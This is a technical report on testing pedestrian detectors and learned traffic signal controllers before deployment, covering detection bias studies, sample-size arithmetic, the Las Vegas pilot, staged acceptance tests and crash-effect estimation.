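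| Lidar | Small or dark objects at long range; people behind vehicles; anyone in heavy rain, snow or fog | Snowflakes, spray, or objects left in the waiting area |

Loops work equally well in darkness and glare, which is one reason agencies have kept them so long, but they cannot detect a pedestrian at the kerb. Dirt is a problem for every optical sensor and may degrade detection gradually. If wind or a passing truck knocks a camera a few degrees out of position, it can stop covering a whole waiting area at once, even though its picture is still sharp.

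The table gives no error rates because they depend on the mounting height, the angle, the settings and the site. Layout matters a lot in Chandler, Arizona, where the city painted blue circles at the corners and a sensor calls the walk signal for anyone standing in one. *Crossing the street on your terms* (Curry, 2026) describes how this pilot began when a resident asked to cross without pressing a button on the Sabbath. A city engineer says it also helps wheelchair users who find the button hard to reach. But people have to know about the circles and be able to see them. The city's account gives no miss rate for people inside or outside the circles.

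### Which people detectors miss most often

Much of the research on unequal detection comes from work on self-driving cars. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four image sets. They had people label the pedestrians by age and gender, and one set already had skin-tone labels. The first version of the study reported that the detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned people.

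That finding disappeared in a later version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, in which the detectors missed 29.7% of dark-skinned and 30.2% of light-skinned pedestrians, a difference that is not statistically significant. Both versions use 3,513 skin-tone labels, so a larger sample doesn't explain the change. The original claim may still appear in arguments about cameras, and *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), another study of detectors for self-driving cars, cites earlier research as evidence of a higher miss rate among people with darker skin.

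The gap between children and adults did not go away. All eight detectors missed children significantly more often, and the average gap was 20 points. These are the average miss rates in the later version:

| Condition | Adults | Children | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 23.8% | 43.9% | 30.2% | 29.7% |
| Day | 18.8% | 41.3% | 27.3% | 27.2% |
| Night | 37.7% | 63.2% | 47.2% | 44.0% |
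| Rain | 29.1% | 50.6% | 45.7% | 44.9% |

The figures for children in rain seem to be based on about 20 children, since every detector's rate is a multiple of 5%. The night figures are based on about 70. But the gap between children and adults hardly changed when Li and colleagues reduced the number of adults to make the groups more equal in size. They suggest that detectors miss children because children take up less of the image. At night, detectors also missed women more often than men (36.6% compared with 33.2%), although there was almost no difference by day.

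Detectors vary widely, so an agency can't assume that its own product is fair because the average is. Faster R-CNN, a general object detector, missed 5% of adults and 26% of children, while PRNet, a detector built for pedestrians, missed 45% of adults and 61% of children. All four general detectors missed light-skinned people more often than dark-skinned people, and the difference was statistically significant for three of them. Three of the four pedestrian detectors missed dark-skinned people more often, but not significantly. The images included only 789 dark-skinned pedestrians, so some detectors could still have a difference of a few percentage points in either direction.

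These percentages show how often the software failed to find a person in a single picture taken from a moving car, not how often a person would fail to get a walk signal. A camera on a pole looks down on a background that rarely changes and may film a waiting person for 30 seconds. If a detector missed a child in 44% of pictures and each picture were independent, it would miss the same child ten times in a row only about once in 3,700 attempts. Successive pictures are not independent, though, because a child in a dark coat under a broken street light is hard to see in all of them.

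The study's test was easier than a real crossing in one respect, because the researchers labelled only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing hiding them. At a real crossing, some people stand behind a signal pole or a parked van. The age gap probably arises because a child fills less of the picture than an adult at the same distance, which is also true with fixed cameras. The results are a good reason to test children separately at an intersection, but they can't predict the miss rate there.

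There is even less evidence about wheelchair users. Li and colleagues did not label disability, because it is hard to identify consistently in images from a car, and their figures exclude cyclists. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* compares eight detectors by body pose and by how much of a person is hidden, and finds that performance differs by pose. That is some reason to check how well detectors recognise people who are sitting, but it does not replace a test with wheelchair users. Radar and lidar do not depend on visible skin colour, but they can still have more difficulty detecting small or low targets.

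### Running a test at the intersection

A test needs a record of who was really there, which researchers call ground truth. The agency can install a separate camera with a different view and have people label each arrival without seeing the detector's results. It can use two labellers and a third person to settle disagreements, as Li and colleagues did. The extra camera must not share the detector's weaknesses. If both are ordinary video cameras that work poorly at night, neither will record a person in a dark coat. A thermal camera can help, as can staged crossings in which staff note the time each volunteer arrives.

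Next, the agency has to decide what counts as a success, which takes more than finding a person in one frame. For a waiting pedestrian, the detector should place a call within a few seconds and hold it until the walk signal starts. It should keep registering a slow walker until they reach the far kerb. A cyclist needs a call at the stop line and enough green to clear the intersection. Five people who arrive together count as one test of the call, because registering any of them brings the walk signal.

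The detector should not control the signal during the test. In this setup, called shadow mode, the system processes live data and staff record its decisions without carrying them out. Pedestrians still get a walk signal automatically or by pressing a button, so they are not affected if the detector misses them. The agency matches the clocks on the detector's log and the labelled video, then compares the two and counts missed calls, late calls and false calls per hour.

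It then reports these counts separately for adults, children, wheelchair users and cyclists, and for day, night, low sun, rain and snow (where it falls). Ordinary footage will contain few people in some of these groups. In the study by Li and colleagues, only 591 of the 20,115 age labels were for children. Staged crossings with volunteers can fill the gaps, provided staff keep traffic stopped whenever someone has to be in the road.

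A software update that improves night detection of cars may also make the software worse at detecting wheelchair users, without the vendor knowing. To check for this, the agency can keep the labelled recordings and run each new version on them before installing it, which is quick and allows a direct comparison with the old version. For radar and lidar, this requires the raw sensor data, which the agency has to request in advance. Old recordings can't reveal a shifted camera or a new tree, so the agency should also run a short live test after any update, repair or change to the mounting.

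Agencies need to write down pass marks before they see the results. The project described in Byington's *Innovative Transportation Solution Project Implementation Report* (2025) revised its performance measures and evaluation criteria along the way. Its benefits exceeded its costs, but the report lists refining pedestrian detection as future work, so a favourable benefit-cost ratio doesn't show that the detectors are good enough to replace a pedestrian push button. The Daniel Island News reports that expansion to other corridors in Charleston depends on whether the Calhoun Street pilot "proves successful", but it mentions no limit on missed calls. Prospective buyers can also learn from trials elsewhere. City of Bellevue's *Safer Signals Pilot Program* set out a sensor test at five intersections in Washington State from June through August 2025, and the Texas Department of Transportation's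 *Smarter Intersections Final Implementation Report* (2025) covers an 18-month pilot. Buyers can ask such agencies for missed-call counts by user group and the labelled video behind them.

### How many crossings are enough

If a detector misses a share $p$ of people, the chance that it registers everyone in $n$ independent crossings is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest miss rate that a perfect result leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

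$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

With 300 crossings, $p$ is 0.00994, so a system that detects every pedestrian in the test could still have a miss rate of about 1%. At a site with 2,000 pedestrians a day, that would be about 20 missed people a day. Dividing three by the number of crossings approximates this upper limit, so showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 crossings without a miss. A single miss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

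The calculation applies to each group separately. If 270 of the 300 crossings were by adults and 30 by wheelchair users, a test with no misses would still be consistent with a miss rate of 9.5% for wheelchair users. Small tests are still likely to expose severe failures. If a detector misses 26% of children, ten staged crossings have a 95% chance of producing at least one miss. An agency with little money can start with ten attempts for each group in the worst conditions, and pay for the longer test only if the detector passes.

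The calculation treats each crossing as an independent test, which is hard to achieve in practice. Three hundred crossings on one sunny afternoon mostly repeat the same test, as do 300 crossings by one volunteer. Spreading the sample over several weeks, with different people and weather, makes the crossings more independent and the result more reliable.

### Buttons, detectors or a walk signal every cycle

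Automatic detection helps people who can't reach a button, don't notice it or assume it does nothing. It can also give slow walkers more time, which an ordinary button can't. Buttons can be broken or out of reach behind a snowbank.

A working pedestrian button registers a press even in the dark or in fog, or when the person pressing it is a child. Many buttons also confirm the press, so the person knows that a walk signal is coming. On accessible signals, the button unit makes a sound that helps blind people find it and vibrates when the walk signal is on. Removing the button would also remove the confirmation and these aids for blind people.

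The controller can accept a call from either a push button or a detector, so a city can use both, and one that already has working buttons saves little by removing them. Suppose 20% of people don't press the button and the detector misses 5% of arrivals. If the two are unrelated, only 1% of people would go unregistered, compared with 5% with the detector alone.

Pedestrian recall, which gives a walk signal in every cycle, eliminates missed pedestrian calls, but it stops traffic unnecessarily when nobody is waiting. If cycles last 90 seconds and people arrive at random, 200 pedestrians an hour means an average of five per cycle, and only about one cycle in 150 has none. Even a perfect detector would prevent very few unnecessary stops there. With ten pedestrians an hour, 78% of cycles have none, so recall would often stop the main road for an empty crosswalk. It therefore makes sense to use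 recall where crowds are steady, and a button supplemented by a detector elsewhere. Detectors can still extend the crossing time in both places, up to a maximum so that a false detection doesn't hold the signal indefinitely.

### The Las Vegas crosswalks

Las Vegas has announced a system that is supposed to make buttons unnecessary. In March 2024, the City of Las Vegas' *City To Test New Safety Technology* (2024) described a $1.4 million federal grant for cameras that would communicate with traffic signals around Fremont Street and were expected to be working in early 2025. Las Vegas Sun's *Las Vegas getting $1.4 million to improve pedestrian safety* (2024) quoted Representative Dina Titus on "significantly reducing pedestrian-related crashes" before any test had taken place. In February 2026, X107.5's *Las Vegas Introduces AI-Driven Smart Signals for Pedestrian Safety* (2026) reported that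 installation and testing were due later that year.

The plan covers 16 intersections and one crossing between intersections, according to *AI Powered Pedestrian Detection Systems SMART Grant*, a page by Parametrix, the consultancy that helped the city win the money. Detectors would register people waiting and crossing, and the signals would adjust their timing to the number and speed of pedestrians. "You don't have to hit a button anymore," Mayor Shelley Berkley told the local television station KTNV in *Las Vegas tests AI technology to improve pedestrian safety at Fremont Street*. But the grant plan included a push-button system that would give vulnerable people longer to cross if they used a government-issued card, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Million-dollar AI project coming to streets of downtown Las Vegas*.

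*Las Vegas pilots SecurOS® Soffit to enhance pedestrian safety near historic Fremont*, an August 2026 press release from the vendor, ISS, announces a lighting system at one intersection, First Street and Ogden Avenue. Its software detects pedestrians and shines LED lights on them as they cross, so that drivers notice them. Neither the release nor the report in Traffic Technology Today mentions any control over the signals.

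News coverage then confused the two systems. *Trafikte ezber bozan sistem devrede*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, says that the lighting will go to all 16 intersections under the federal grant. It adds that over 70 American cities have begun to use it, but in the vendor's release that number refers to communities committed to Vision Zero, a policy of eliminating traffic deaths. Chemello (2026), in *New AI That Detects Body Language And Eye Contact At Las Vegas*, credits the technology with reading pedestrians' intentions. Sözcü attributes that claim to a road safety specialist at the University of Nevada, and the vendor's release does not make it. If the signals did rely on eye contact, they could miss someone looking at a phone while waiting, so this function would need its own test.

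The lighting and the signals also need different tests. For the lighting, the agency has to measure how often the beam fails to follow someone and whether more drivers yield. In SecurityInfoWatch's *ISS SecurOS Soffit Deployed at Dublin (Ohio) Pedestrian Crossing* (2026), a city official says more drivers are yielding, but the article includes no counts. For the signals, the agency has to check whether everyone gets a walk signal and enough time to cross.

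The *Letter of Support* for the grant from the Office of Rep. Dina Titus states that the signals there now follow a set schedule and do not respond to pedestrians or vehicles. If some of those crossings already show a walk signal every cycle, making it depend on a camera would create a new risk that the system could miss a waiting pedestrian and not show the signal. The area has at least 24 million visitors a year, and detection can save the least time at the busiest crossings.

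Sözcü reports that the pilot will last two years and that the mayor might return to push buttons if it disappoints. Keeping the buttons and any automatic walk signals in service throughout would avoid that risk. Testing 300 crossings at each of the 17 sites would produce 5,100 one-minute videos. Two labellers, each reviewing every video, would need about 170 hours in total, a small expense in a $1.4 million project. The staged crossings with children and wheelchair users, at night and in the rain, would take longer to arrange, partly because the city gets little rain.

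## Testing a signal controller before it runs a street

Once the detectors pass, the agency can test the software that uses their data to set the timings. A careful programme has six stages: a calibrated simulation, stress tests in that simulation, tests with real controller hardware, shadow mode, supervised operation at one intersection, and wider use. Mistakes in the first four stages harm nobody on the road, so the agency should find most faults there.

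Conventional adaptive systems can go through the same stages, but learned controllers need them more because engineers usually can't read the decision rule and check it in advance. The studies of learned controllers described below stop at simulation or a laboratory bench, so the advice on later stages is based on engineering reasoning, not trial results.

### Building a simulation that matches the street

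Calibration means adjusting a model of the intersection until it reproduces what happens there under the current signal. The agency needs turning counts, approach speeds, queue lengths and the rate at which queued cars leave on green. It then checks the model against a day of data it didn't use for the adjustment.

Small errors in a traffic model can change the test result. Suppose queued cars in the model leave two seconds apart, so a 30-second green lets 15 through in each lane. If real drivers leave 2.4 seconds apart, only 12 or 13 get through. With 14 cars arriving in each lane per 90-second cycle, the simulated queue clears every time, while the real one grows by about 60 cars an hour.

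The simulation in the Kuwait study, *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, is only partly calibrated. Its traffic volumes come from sensors at an intersection on Kuwait's Second Ring Road, and its layout comes from map data. But queues discharge at the simulator's default rate, every vehicle is an identical passenger car, and the study did not compare simulated queues with real ones.

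A calibrated simulation can reveal programming errors, neglected side streets and increases in delay, but not how real drivers and pedestrians will react. The project should stop if the simulation cannot reproduce today's queues, or if the new controller does no better than well-tuned actuated control.

### Why actuated control is the fairer comparison

Fixed timing is easy to beat because it gives green to empty streets. If a fixed plan stops the main road for 35 seconds in every 90-second cycle, all night, a driver who arrives at random has a 39% chance of meeting a red. Drivers who meet one wait 17.5 seconds on average, so the average across all drivers is 6.8 seconds. If a side-street car turns up in only one cycle in ten, actuated control skips the red in the other nine and cuts that average to about 0.7 seconds. A learned controller could therefore achieve a 90% reduction over the fixed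 plan while doing no more than a detector and a simple rule can.

Actuated control is also what most American agencies would otherwise run. For a fair test, it needs working detectors, up-to-date settings and the same minimum greens and clearance intervals as the new controller. Otherwise, gains from repairing a detector may be mistaken for gains from the new controller.

A baseline labelled "actuated" can be weak. In the Kuwait study, the learned controller cut delay by 46% compared with fixed timing and 34% compared with a rule labelled actuated. That rule sets the length of each green from the queue at the start, from 15 seconds with no queue to 60 seconds with 50 or more vehicles. Ten queued vehicles get 24 seconds, even if they have all left after 12. Ordinary actuated control would end the green soon after the last vehicle left, subject to the minimum green, and could skip a phase with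 no call. The 34% therefore probably overstates the benefit over ordinary actuated control.

Kwesiga and colleagues set a harder test by optimising the actuated settings separately for each traffic pattern, including patterns the learned controller had not been trained on. They tested traffic from half of the intersection's capacity to slightly above capacity, because the choice of controller makes little difference outside that range. In light traffic the minimum greens determine most of the timing, and in an overload nearly every phase runs to its maximum. The 11 to 32% reductions in delay therefore don't apply to quiet nights or gridlock.

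### Near-collisions and simulated drivers who don't crash

Delay is easy to measure in a simulator, but safety needs a surrogate safety measure, which counts or measures near-collisions when crashes are too rare to compare. Two are common. Time to collision (TTC) is how long two road users have before they hit each other if neither changes speed or direction. For one car following another,

$$TTC = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{speed of following car} - \text{speed of leading car}}$$

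If the leading car has slowed to 30 mph (44 ft/s) for a yellow light and the car 33 feet behind is still going 45 mph (66 ft/s), the gap is closing at 22 ft/s, so the time to collision (TTC) is 33/22, or 1.5 seconds. Analysts often count a TTC below about 1.5 seconds as a conflict.

Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If a pedestrian steps out of a turning car's path 10.0 seconds after the green begins and the car reaches that spot at 11.2 seconds, the PET is 1.2 seconds. Calculating PET requires only two times from a video, whereas time to collision (TTC) requires continuous speeds and positions. But if the driver brakes hard and waits for the pedestrian to finish crossing, the PET may be four seconds, which looks safe. TTC would show the close call, so it helps to use both.

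A simulator can mislead on either measure. SUMO, the simulator in most of these studies, normally uses a car-following model that Krauss described in 1998 as "collision free". Each simulated driver picks a speed that still allows a stop if the car in front brakes, and is never distracted. A controller that ends greens just as fast cars reach the dilemma zone would therefore show no rear-end crashes, the same result as one that waits for them to pass. The Kuwait model also assumes that every driver obeys the signal, so it would show no red-light running even with a controller that would lead real drivers to run reds.

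Low TTC and PET values can still occur in such a model, but they depend on the assumed driver behaviour as well as the signal. Guessing how often drivers are careless creates the opposite problem, as with the 40% chance of failing to give way in the CFLight study. The agency can instead film the existing intersection, measure TTC and PET there, and adjust the simulated drivers until the model gives similar values. If the video shows 30 conflicts a day and the model produces five, the model is not yet fit to compare safety.

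### Stress tests with unfamiliar traffic

A controller that does well on the traffic it trained on can do badly on other traffic. Kwesiga and colleagues compared two versions of their learned controller, one trained on a single traffic pattern and the other on three. They scored the difference between patterns from 0 (identical) to 1. On a pattern that differed from its training pattern by 0.603, the version trained on one pattern caused longer delays than actuated control for eastbound traffic going straight or turning left from the main street. When the difference was 0.216, it beat actuated control on most movements.

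The version trained on three patterns did better than actuated control on most movements in both tests. But the difficult pattern had a difference score of only 0.349 from the closest of those three, so this version faced a smaller change than the first version did. The experiment supports training on varied traffic, but doesn't show how the controller would perform on a pattern very different from all three.

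The Kuwait study trained a controller on weekday traffic and tested it on weekend traffic. It also tested the controller with traffic volumes raised and lowered by 15%. The table gives average delay per vehicle in seconds.

| Traffic | Fixed timing | Queue-based rule | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50.7 | 41.5 | 27.2 |
| 15% lower | 43.3 | 35.8 | 26.3 |
| 15% higher | 52.1 | 46.8 | 29.4 |
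| Friday | 44.5 | 34.7 | 25.9 |
| Saturday | 48.6 | 40.2 | 26.6 |

Friday is a weekend day in Kuwait, and midday prayers affect traffic. The learned controller still performed best in every test, and its delay varied by only a few seconds. These disturbances were mild, though. A closed lane or a football crowd can change traffic by much more than 15%, and the tests included no faulty sensors, bad weather or pedestrians.

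In *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors*, Song, Eder and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which control fails. They define a controller's capacity region as the combinations of traffic volumes it can serve without queues growing indefinitely. Outside that region, average delay has little meaning because it depends on how long the simulation runs. If 50 more cars arrive each hour than can leave, the queue is 50 cars longer after one hour and 100 after two.

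Song and colleagues simulated a road with three intersections, one lane in each direction and no turns. They trained three types of learned controller with 700 vehicles an hour from each direction. All three remained stable over a substantially larger set of traffic volumes than the baseline, the max-pressure rule, which gives green to the phase with the largest difference between the queues it serves and those on the roads ahead. The researchers plotted these sets of volumes but did not give a number for how much larger they were. They did not test actuated control.

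Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) show in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* that max-pressure can be a weak baseline. They simulated a grid and four networks based on Cologne and Ingolstadt, and blocked lanes at two random places in each simulated hour. Drivers slowed down near the blockage, changed lanes or took another route. The table gives average travel time in seconds, first without incidents and then with them. The "busiest approach" rule gives green to the phase with the most approaching vehicles. One learned design trains each signal independently, and the other adds regional managers that coordinate the signals.

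| Network | Fixed timing | Busiest approach | Max-pressure | Independent learned | Coordinated learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 16 intersections | 205 → 214 | 145 → 161 | 160 → 182 | 146 → 192 | 216 → 234 |
| Cologne, 3 intersections | 76 → 117 | 135 → 158 | 129 → 190 | 92 → 150 | 88 → 127 |
| Cologne, 8 intersections | 115 → 129 | 85 → 93 | 92 → 108 | 86 → 102 | 98 → 109 |
| Ingolstadt, 21 intersections | 295 → 309 | 302 → 334 | 551 → 551 | 243 → 263 | 253 → 282 |

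In three of these four networks, a simple method had a shorter travel time during incidents than any of the study's four learned designs. (The table omits a fifth network because the published results list one rule twice for it.) In Ingolstadt, max-pressure took almost twice as long as fixed timing even without incidents, so beating max-pressure alone proves little. The comparison also favors the learned controllers, because their figures come from the best stretch of training. It includes no actuated control.

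Training with incidents did not reliably help, and in many cases controllers trained on normal traffic handled incidents better. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the controllers trained with incidents had adapted too closely to particular blockages. The researchers also let controllers keep learning after the incidents began. On the grid, average travel time under the independent design jumped from about 150 seconds to nearly 400, then recovered unevenly. An agency can avoid that risk by freezing the controller before it reaches a street and retesting every retrained version.

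Nguyen and colleagues conclude that current learned controllers are not ready for reliable use on real roads. Their results support this conclusion for incidents, though their model relies partly on assumed driver behaviour.

An agency's own stress tests can include blocked exits, failed detectors, a crowd of pedestrians and a long spell with one car on the side street. The agency should stop the project if the controller exceeds a waiting limit in any test, or if queues keep growing long after a blockage has cleared.

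### Searching for dangerous traffic patterns

Hand-picked tests cover only the problems someone thought of. The preprint *Safety testing and enhancement of urban traffic signals for safe deployment* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated way to search for others. A second learning program varies the traffic demand in a simulator and looks for patterns in which the signal controller under test produces severe near-collisions. The program doesn't need access to the controller's internal workings, so an agency could in principle use the method on a vendor's product.

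The failures it finds are therefore hazardous patterns of demand, not broken detectors or software faults. To judge how much each one matters, the researchers combine the severity of the simulated conflicts with the likelihood of the pattern, which they estimate from more than 11 years of traffic volumes at real signals. In simplified form,

$$\text{expected risk} = \sum_{i} p_i \, s_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of traffic pattern $i$ and $s_i$ is the severity of the conflicts it causes. With invented numbers, a pattern that occurs 1% of the time and has a severity of 50 adds 0.5 to the risk. One that occurs half the time and has a severity of 0.6 adds only 0.3.

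Controllers that did badly then received extra training on the patterns that had exposed their weaknesses. This consistently lowered the expected risk in simulation, and worked significantly better than retraining that ignored the dangerous patterns. It reduced traffic efficiency by a slight to modest amount. Targeted retraining therefore appears more promising than the random incidents in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, although the two studies measured different things.

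A lower score in a simulator does not show that there will be fewer crashes on a street. Past traffic volumes give little or no weight to a pattern that has never occurred, such as traffic after a new stadium opens. Retraining can also create new weaknesses, so the agency should repeat the search on the retrained version. If a severe failure keeps returning, the agency should stop the project even if the failure is rare, unless a fixed limit in the cabinet can prevent it.

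### What changes between the simulator and the street

Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, tested which differences between training and real use do the most harm. They trained controllers in one simulator, CityFlow, and ran them in SUMO, which stood in for the real world. The models covered ten networks from five places in the United States, Germany and China. The researchers first matched the two simulators on travel time and the number of vehicles served, then introduced one kind of difference at a time, in 33 settings:

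- Observation: noisy counts, dead detectors, or detectors that cover only the last 10 to 100 metres before the stop line.
- Action: a request that takes effect late, or that the signal's phase rules forbid.
- Traffic behaviour: lighter or heavier vehicle loads, rain or snow.
- Goals: an agency that gives more weight to safety, emissions or fairness than the training reward did.

All four made performance worse. Late action, a delay of 20 to 60 seconds between a request and the signal change, increased travel time the most. Al Rafi and colleagues had countdown signals in mind, but a wide crosswalk can have a similar effect. If the software requests a change just as a pedestrian starts crossing the 80-foot road in the earlier examples, the cabinet has to finish the 22.9-second clearance time first. By then the queues that prompted the request may have changed.

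The researchers also tried 18 remedies. For late action, the best ones predicted what traffic would look like when the signal changed. They worked across the networks, even when the real delay was longer than the software assumed. Remedies for the other kinds of difference were less dependable. With dead detectors, even the best remedy often made traffic worse. An agency therefore needs more than a vendor's general assurance that a controller is "robust" and has to ask which disturbance the vendor tested, and on what road layout.

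This benchmark uses a second simulator without pedestrians in place of a real street, so it helps rank problems but can't measure how much performance a controller would lose at a real intersection.

### Tests with the real cabinet controller

The next stage, hardware-in-the-loop testing, replaces the simulated signal with a real cabinet controller on a bench. As simulated cars approach, the timing software sends its request to the controller, and the controller's actual greens and reds determine when the cars move. The *HILS Instruction Manual*, on Oregon's state website, explains that simulation software may lack the advanced functions of a real controller. A bench test can therefore catch errors before anyone changes a signal in the field.

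Zhang, Zachár and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Real-Time Phase Control in Traffic Signal Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation*, connected the traffic simulator SUMO to a commercial Econolite controller. Their linking software translates each decision into a standard command, checks the controller's lights ten times a second, and discards any new request that arrives before the last one is complete. If the expected green does not appear within ten seconds, the software stops sending commands until a person or another program restarts it.

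The linking software added less than a millisecond on average before sending a command. Without pedestrians, a complete signal change took about 5.2 seconds, nearly all of it the three-second yellow and two-second all-red. With a 22.9-second pedestrian clearance, a normal change would exceed the test's ten-second limit, be treated as a fault and shut down the link. A simulation in which the signal changes as soon as it is requested would not reveal this problem.

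In the bench setup, the software was the only source of requests, so when it stopped, the controller received no requests to change phase. On a street, that could leave one green showing indefinitely unless the cabinet has its own detectors or automatic calls. An engineer can test for this by unplugging the cable during each phase.

The published description also contains an error in its table of conflicting phases. It defines a 1 as a pair that conflicts, but the 1s in the table mark pairs that can safely run together, including ones used in the experiment. The mistake is probably in the write-up and not in the software. Someone who copied the table as described would block the safe pairs and allow dangerous ones, and only the cabinet's own protections would then prevent conflicting greens. Eight phases form 28 possible pairs, of which eight are compatible. The other 20 are few enough that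 a tester can send every one and confirm that both the software and the cabinet reject it.

Minnesota's transportation department ran a similar test of max-pressure, an adaptive method that is not learned. Its report, *Toward implementation of max-pressure control on Minnesota roads* (2024), describes a bench test with a Q-Free controller and concludes that the method can run safely on North American hardware. That conclusion is about whether the equipment carries out commands correctly, and neither bench test measured crashes or the behaviour of real drivers. If a bench test produces a conflicting green, a shortened clearance interval or a signal stuck after a lost connection, the project should stop at this stage.

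### Shadow mode on live traffic

Timing software, like detectors, can run in shadow mode while the existing controller still operates the signal. Software that makes one decision every ten seconds will make about 240,000 in four weeks. Staff can count how often the data arrived late, how often the cabinet would have rejected a request, and how often the software failed to request a green for someone waiting.

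They can also look for risky moments by using detector data to check whether a fast car was in the dilemma zone when the software issued a command to end a green that was actually showing.

Shadow mode can't measure the delay the new controller would cause. Suppose the software would have switched to the side street at 8:00:10, but the existing signal switches at 8:00:25. The side-street queue grows for another 15 seconds, and the software's next decision responds to a queue that its own choice would have prevented. The gap between the real queues and the ones the software would have produced can grow with every decision. Engineers can still get a simulated estimate of the delay by loading the recorded queues into the calibrated simulation at regular intervals and running the new controller from each of those points.

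If the signal often rejects the software's requests, the project should return to bench testing, because the software's model of what the signal can do is wrong. Repeated failure to serve a waiting person should stop the project.

### One intersection, then several

The first street trial should take place at an intersection with a good record, clear sightlines and enough room for queues. A trained operator watches throughout and can switch the signal back to its previous controller. Alternating the old and new controllers daily for eight weeks spreads changes in weather and traffic across both. The order has to vary so that neither controller always runs on the same days of the week.

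This is the only stage so far that shows how people respond. Drivers may hesitate when phases come in an unfamiliar order, and pedestrians may stop waiting. But the stage is too short to judge safety by counting crashes. At an intersection with three injury crashes a year, a new controller that left the risk unchanged would average 0.23 crashes in its 28 days, with a 79% chance of none. If it doubled the risk, the chance of none would still be 63%.

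Conflicts are more frequent than crashes. If video shows 100 conflicts with a PET below 1.5 seconds under the old controller and 130 under the new one, the difference of 30 is about twice the expected random variation of $\sqrt{230}$, or about 15. With counts of 10 and 13, the same 30% increase could easily be chance. Conflicts tend to bunch on particular days, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

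The agency should end the trial early if a pedestrian or driver waits longer than the limit, if the operator repeatedly has to intervene for safety, or if conflicts clearly increase. An increase in conflicts involving pedestrians should count even if total conflicts fall.

Wider use adds problems that don't appear at a single intersection, such as queues that reach back to the next signal. In a somewhat encouraging test, Song and colleagues copied a controller trained on three intersections to 13 simulated ones without retraining it, and up to 57% of vehicles passed all 13 without stopping. But the main road carried traffic in only one direction, and the side streets had little traffic.

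In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, copies of one controller did less well on an irregular network. When the controllers were trained without incidents and then tested with them, travel time for this design rose by 20% on the uniform grid and by 192% on the three-intersection Cologne road. With controllers trained separately for each intersection, it rose by 61% on the grid and 36% on the Cologne road. Success at one location is therefore weak evidence for a different layout, and each new site needs its own simulation, bench check and short shadow period. Expansion should pause if any site fails or if queues start to block a neighbouring intersection. Even with these checks, measuring the effect on crashes takes years of data and comparison sites.

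### A model acceptance sheet

The thresholds below are illustrative and don't come from a standard. An agency should set its own before testing begins, based on its traffic, its crossings and the limits already set in the signal cabinet. If a result falls between "pass" and "stop", the vendor corrects the fault and repeats the stage. A missing measurement can't count as a pass.

| Stage | Measurement | Pass (illustrative) | Stop (illustrative) |
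|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated simulation | Simulated queues compared with a day not used for calibration | Within 10% | Still more than 20% off after recalibration |
| Calibrated simulation | Average delay compared with retuned actuated control | At least 5% lower | No improvement after one round of changes |
| Stress tests | Longest wait after a call, in every test | 90 seconds or less | More than 120 seconds after one round of changes |
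| Stress tests | Conflicts with TTC or PET below 1.5 seconds, compared with actuated control | No increase for any group of road users | More than 10% higher for any group |
| Stress tests | Recovery after a blocked lane reopens | Normal queues within 15 minutes | Queues still growing after 30 minutes |
| Real controller hardware | All 20 forbidden phase pairs | Software and cabinet refuse every one | Cabinet accepts any |
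| Real controller hardware | Connection cut during each phase | Every phase with a call still gets a green | Any phase remains unserved |
| Shadow mode, four weeks | Requests the cabinet would refuse | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | More than 1 in 100 |
| Shadow mode, four weeks | Waiting people for whom the software requests no green within 90 seconds | None | Any repeat after a correction |
| One intersection, eight weeks | Conflicts on video, separately for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers | No increase beyond random variation | Clear increase for any group |
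| One intersection, eight weeks | Safety interventions by the operator | None in the last four weeks | More than two with the same cause |
| Wider use | Queues that block another intersection | No more often than before | Daily blocking for a week |

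## Measuring whether adaptive signals reduce crashes

To find out whether new signals reduce crashes, researchers need years of crash records and an estimate of how many crashes would have happened without the change. They express the result as a crash modification factor (CMF), the number of crashes with a treatment divided by the number expected without it. A CMF of 0.90 means 10% fewer crashes than expected, and 1.10 means 10% more.

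The studies below cover conventional adaptive systems and signals that engineers retimed using better data. Their results conflict, partly because it is hard to estimate how many crashes would have happened without these changes.

### Regression to the mean

Agencies tend to install new signals where crashes have recently been high, so almost any treatment appears to reduce crashes. Suppose a city has 100 identical intersections that each average eight injury crashes a year. By chance, about 11 of them will have 12 or more in a given year, with an average of 13. If the city installs adaptive signals at those 11 and the signals have no effect, crashes will still fall by almost 40% the next year, to about eight per intersection, because of what statisticians call regression to the mean.

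A longer record reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the city had picked the worst 11 intersections using three years of crash data instead of one, the drop would still be about a quarter. Ordinary comparison sites don't solve it either, because they show the area's overall crash trend but weren't chosen for having just had a bad few years.

### The empirical Bayes method

The empirical Bayes before-after method estimates an intersection's normal crash count from two sources, its own record and the record of similar intersections. Jin, Chowdhury and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the impacts of crash prediction models on quantifying safety effectiveness*, set out the steps. Researchers first take crash data from similar intersections without the treatment and fit a formula that predicts crashes from traffic volume, the number of lanes and other features. They then combine the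 prediction for the treated intersection, $P$, with the number of crashes it actually had before the change, $O$:

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + kP} \qquad\qquad E = wP + (1-w)O$$

Here $E$ is the expected count and $w$ is the weight on the prediction. The overdispersion, $k$, measures how much similar intersections differ for reasons the formula leaves out. The more they differ, the less weight the prediction gets.

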